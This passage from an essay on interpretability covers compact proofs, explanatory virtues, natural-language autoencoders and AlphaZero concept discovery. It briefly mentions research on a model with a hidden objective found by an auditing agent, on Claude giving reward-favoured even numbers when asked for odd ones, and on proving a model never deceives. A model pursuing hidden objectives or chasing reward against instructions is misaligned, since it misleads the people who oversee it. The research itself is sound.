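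More test examples from the same dataset would not have exposed the problem, because they would have had the full stops too. Kantamneni and colleagues found it by asking what the feature responded to. They could have found it without an SAE, since an ordinary logistic regression probe trained on the same task was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

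## Must a person be able to follow the explanation?

The fault in the ChatGPT detector can be stated in one sentence, and anyone who has read that sentence can tell when the detector will fail. Most of what happens inside a network can't be summarized so briefly. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so researchers already have an exact description of it. Their predictions are limited by how hard that description is to understand. A short account of the network is easier to use but may be false.

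### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this trade-off. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

The researchers then tried to prove that each model was right at least a certain percentage of the time. The obvious method is to run the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and doesn't show how the model works. Gross and colleagues wanted proofs that needed far less arithmetic but still guaranteed an accuracy close to the real one.

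To find them, they used what they knew about the mechanism. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets relative to the others by about 3.4. In the sequence 40, 35, 35, 35, the 40 gets over 99% of the attention. In 40, 39, 39, 39, it gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%.

Gross and colleagues showed that most of the sequences don't need to be checked, because an attention head outputs a weighted average. To cover 7, 40, 22, 9, they only had to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as 7, 40, 7, 9 and 22, 40, 22, 9. This leaves roughly 64³ combinations to check instead of 64⁴. By also reusing intermediate results, they cut the arithmetic by a factor of about four million. For shorter proofs, they had to use everything they knew about the mechanism.

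| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst about the unexplained parts of the model. Suppose two parts contribute to the score of the right answer. On some inputs the first adds 1 and the second adds 5, and on the rest the first adds 5 and the second adds 1, so the total is always 6. Someone who studies the parts separately can guarantee only 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who knows what makes them vary can guarantee 6. The refinement missing from the last row of the table uses such knowledge, and it doubles the guarantee without lengthening the proof.

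More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and their guarantees were better for models that fit this assumption more closely.

Gross and colleagues admit that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from their proofs. They also couldn't shorten the part about copying. More seriously, small unexplained errors in different parts of a network may combine in ways nobody understands. A proof that allows for the worst combination can give a worthless guarantee even though the real errors are tiny. This happened with a single layer, and nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for large models.

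Even the shortest of these proofs takes about two million operations, too many for a person to follow. A person can still follow the argument that the calculation gives a valid guarantee.

### Choosing between explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs promising because they reward several good qualities of an explanation at once. The paper calls these qualities explanatory virtues and takes them from four accounts of science.

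| Account | What makes an explanation good |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It makes the evidence probable, makes definite predictions, was plausible beforehand, and accounts for observations together as well as singly |
| Kuhnian | It is accurate, consistent, simple and wide in scope, and fits evidence that arrives later |
| Deutschian (after the physicist David Deutsch) | Evidence could refute it, and it is hard to vary |
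| Nomological | It appeals to general laws |

An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

log P(x | E) − k(E),

where P(x | E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the evidence x, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Any small change to such an explanation must lose at least as much on one term as it gains on the other.

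We can try this on the models that pick the largest number. One explanation is that a model outputs the largest number 99.92% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 63 at random. A second explanation is perfectly accurate because it adds a list of the 13,400 or so sequences that the model gets wrong. Each entry in the list takes 24 bits for the sequence and 6 for the wrong answer. Without the list, each mistake has a probability of 0.0008/63 and takes about 16 bits to encode, so writing the list out in full uses 30 bits per mistake to save 16. If the mistakes followed no pattern, even the shortest possible encoding of the list would only match the total length without it. A short rule that covered thousands of mistakes would be worth adding. Gross and colleagues found that copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, which is a possible start for such a rule.

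Including the list makes the explanation more accurate but less simple. An engineer who needs to know exactly when the model fails would still want the list.

Different measures of simplicity can also conflict. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a hundred features for the word "the" may need very few of them for any one sentence, but its whole dictionary takes longer to write down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging SAEs by description length rather than the number of active features discouraged unwanted feature splitting.

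Ayonrinde and Jaburi also mention a real dispute, in which two teams gave incompatible explanations of the same model. The model's task was to combine permutations, or ways of rearranging a set of objects. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues thought the network represented each permutation as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues thought it sorted permutations into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and worked out the class of the answer. The matrix account has wider scope, because the rotations used in modular addition are a special case of it, but the class account gives more detail about what individual neurons respond to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary above the other virtues, but they don't specify how much accuracy to give up for wider scope, so reasonable people could choose different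 explanations.

Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter with compact proofs. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either older account alone. Their own fuller account, a step towards unifying the two, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a property of an explanation as a virtue only if it is a sign that the explanation is true. None of their virtues requires that a person be able to follow the explanation.

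### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians had to decide how much it matters whether a person can follow a proof. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered the smallest of them. They compiled a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one. A computer then checked that any map containing one of these arrangements can be shrunk to a smaller map, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map can be turned into one for the original. Since every map smaller than the smallest exception can be coloured with four colours, the exception can be too, so it can't exist. The outline is easy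 to follow, but the computer needed more than a thousand hours, and nobody could check its work by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey proofs, meaning read them through and check them. He thought that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem let a kind of experimental evidence into mathematics. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether a proof is correct, not part of what makes it a proof.

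Mathematicians have missed errors in proofs they could read. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The best-known error in Appel and Haken's later computer-assisted proof, since repaired, was in a part worked out by hand.

In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which Coq, a general-purpose proof checker, verified every step. Readers now have to trust a small, heavily used program instead of one written for this problem. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but many would still like a proof that shows why four colours are enough.

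They could accept a proof they couldn't survey partly because everybody understood what it was supposed to prove. "The largest of four numbers" is just as clear. But to prove that a language model never deceives anyone, someone would first have to define deception in terms of the model's inputs, outputs or activations, and people would have to understand that definition to know whether the proof was about the right thing.

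### Fluent text about activations

Natural-language autoencoders have the opposite problem, because anyone can read their explanations but nobody can be sure they are true. The activation verbaliser in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is half of one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study and train them together:

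1. The verbaliser receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short passages about them.
2. The reconstructor sees only these passages and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activations closer to the originals.

The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means rebuilding them perfectly. A system can score well even if its text is false or unreadable. The text stays readable because the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalise it for moving too far from that style.

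The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and these stayed about as common throughout training even as reconstruction improved. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the explanations for themes and confirming any findings by other means. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the much bolder subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

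In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies the right activations, which a false description can also do. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks about "the man drinking a martini", and the listener knows who is meant even though the man's glass contains water.

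Some evidence suggests that the explanations' ordinary meaning matters. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies don't seem to be using a private code. Deleting true statements also worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was too noisy to identify which statements in a particular explanation were true.

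Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited explanations to change what a model did. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result would be the same if the activations recorded the instructions, or just a leaning towards one kind of answer. That seems right, so the experiment supports the explanation's claim about rewards better than its claim about what the model believes.

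Better training can remove some of the false statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which a second language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. The statements became substantially more accurate, but doing this throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges. The second model also can't check statements about what the model being explained is thinking, the statements people most want to rely on.

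Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training could make explanations less useful even as reconstruction improved. For example, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written. They also cite a finding that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

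Sometimes people hardly read the explanations at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model with a hidden objective, like the one in the blind auditing game. With a natural-language autoencoder, the agent could find the objective without searching the training data, a step that had made the original game much easier. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't mention the objective. One AI system wrote the explanations, a second used them, and a third graded the second's reports. Two researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until it agreed with them. They could judge those reports because they already knew the objective, which nobody would know in a real investigation.

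### Teaching chess champions

A direct way to find out whether people can understand something inside a network is to teach it to them and test them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any person, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already found many human chess concepts in the program, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have.

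Researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for directions in activation space along which the chosen line scored higher. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then do better on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's games account for the direction better than activations from human games did, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

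Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
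| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead.

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error would be at least 0.3, so the evidence for improvement is weaker than the reported error suggests.

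Schut and colleagues also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They did make that comparison with the weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less likely to be affected. The new puzzles may also have been easier.

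If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they came close to passing de Regt's test, since they could work out what to do in a new position without AlphaZero's calculations. But nobody could say exactly what they had learned, and the researchers offered only rough descriptions, which they warned were probably incomplete. A few exceptional people can apparently use an explanation before anyone can write it down.

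### New words

Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) generalise this suggestion in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that machines have different concepts from people, and that familiar words for what happens inside a network will therefore mislead. If researchers label a neuron "sentiment" because it tracks whether a review is positive, readers will assume that the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment. A label like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the two may differ.

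Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would help researchers find a useful level of detail. People keep using a word only if it applies to many situations and still tells them something, which rules out both a list of every weight and a remark like "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material". Words also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

In a small demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary by training the numbers that represent each new word, without changing the model's weights. Putting some of these words in a prompt let them control the length and variety of the model's responses. Another word stood for what the model itself treats as a good response.

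One objection is that existing words are enough if we use longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but reply that conversation would be hopeless if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. The title of their paper still seems too strong, because Nanda and colleagues could use the ordinary words "mine" and "yours" to describe how Othello-GPT represents the board, once they had found the right distinction.

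Hewitt and colleagues also accept that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it. Someone could use a new word to get shorter answers without knowing anything about how the model produces them. To learn what such a word means, people would probably need what the grandmasters had: a set of examples, then new cases they could get wrong.
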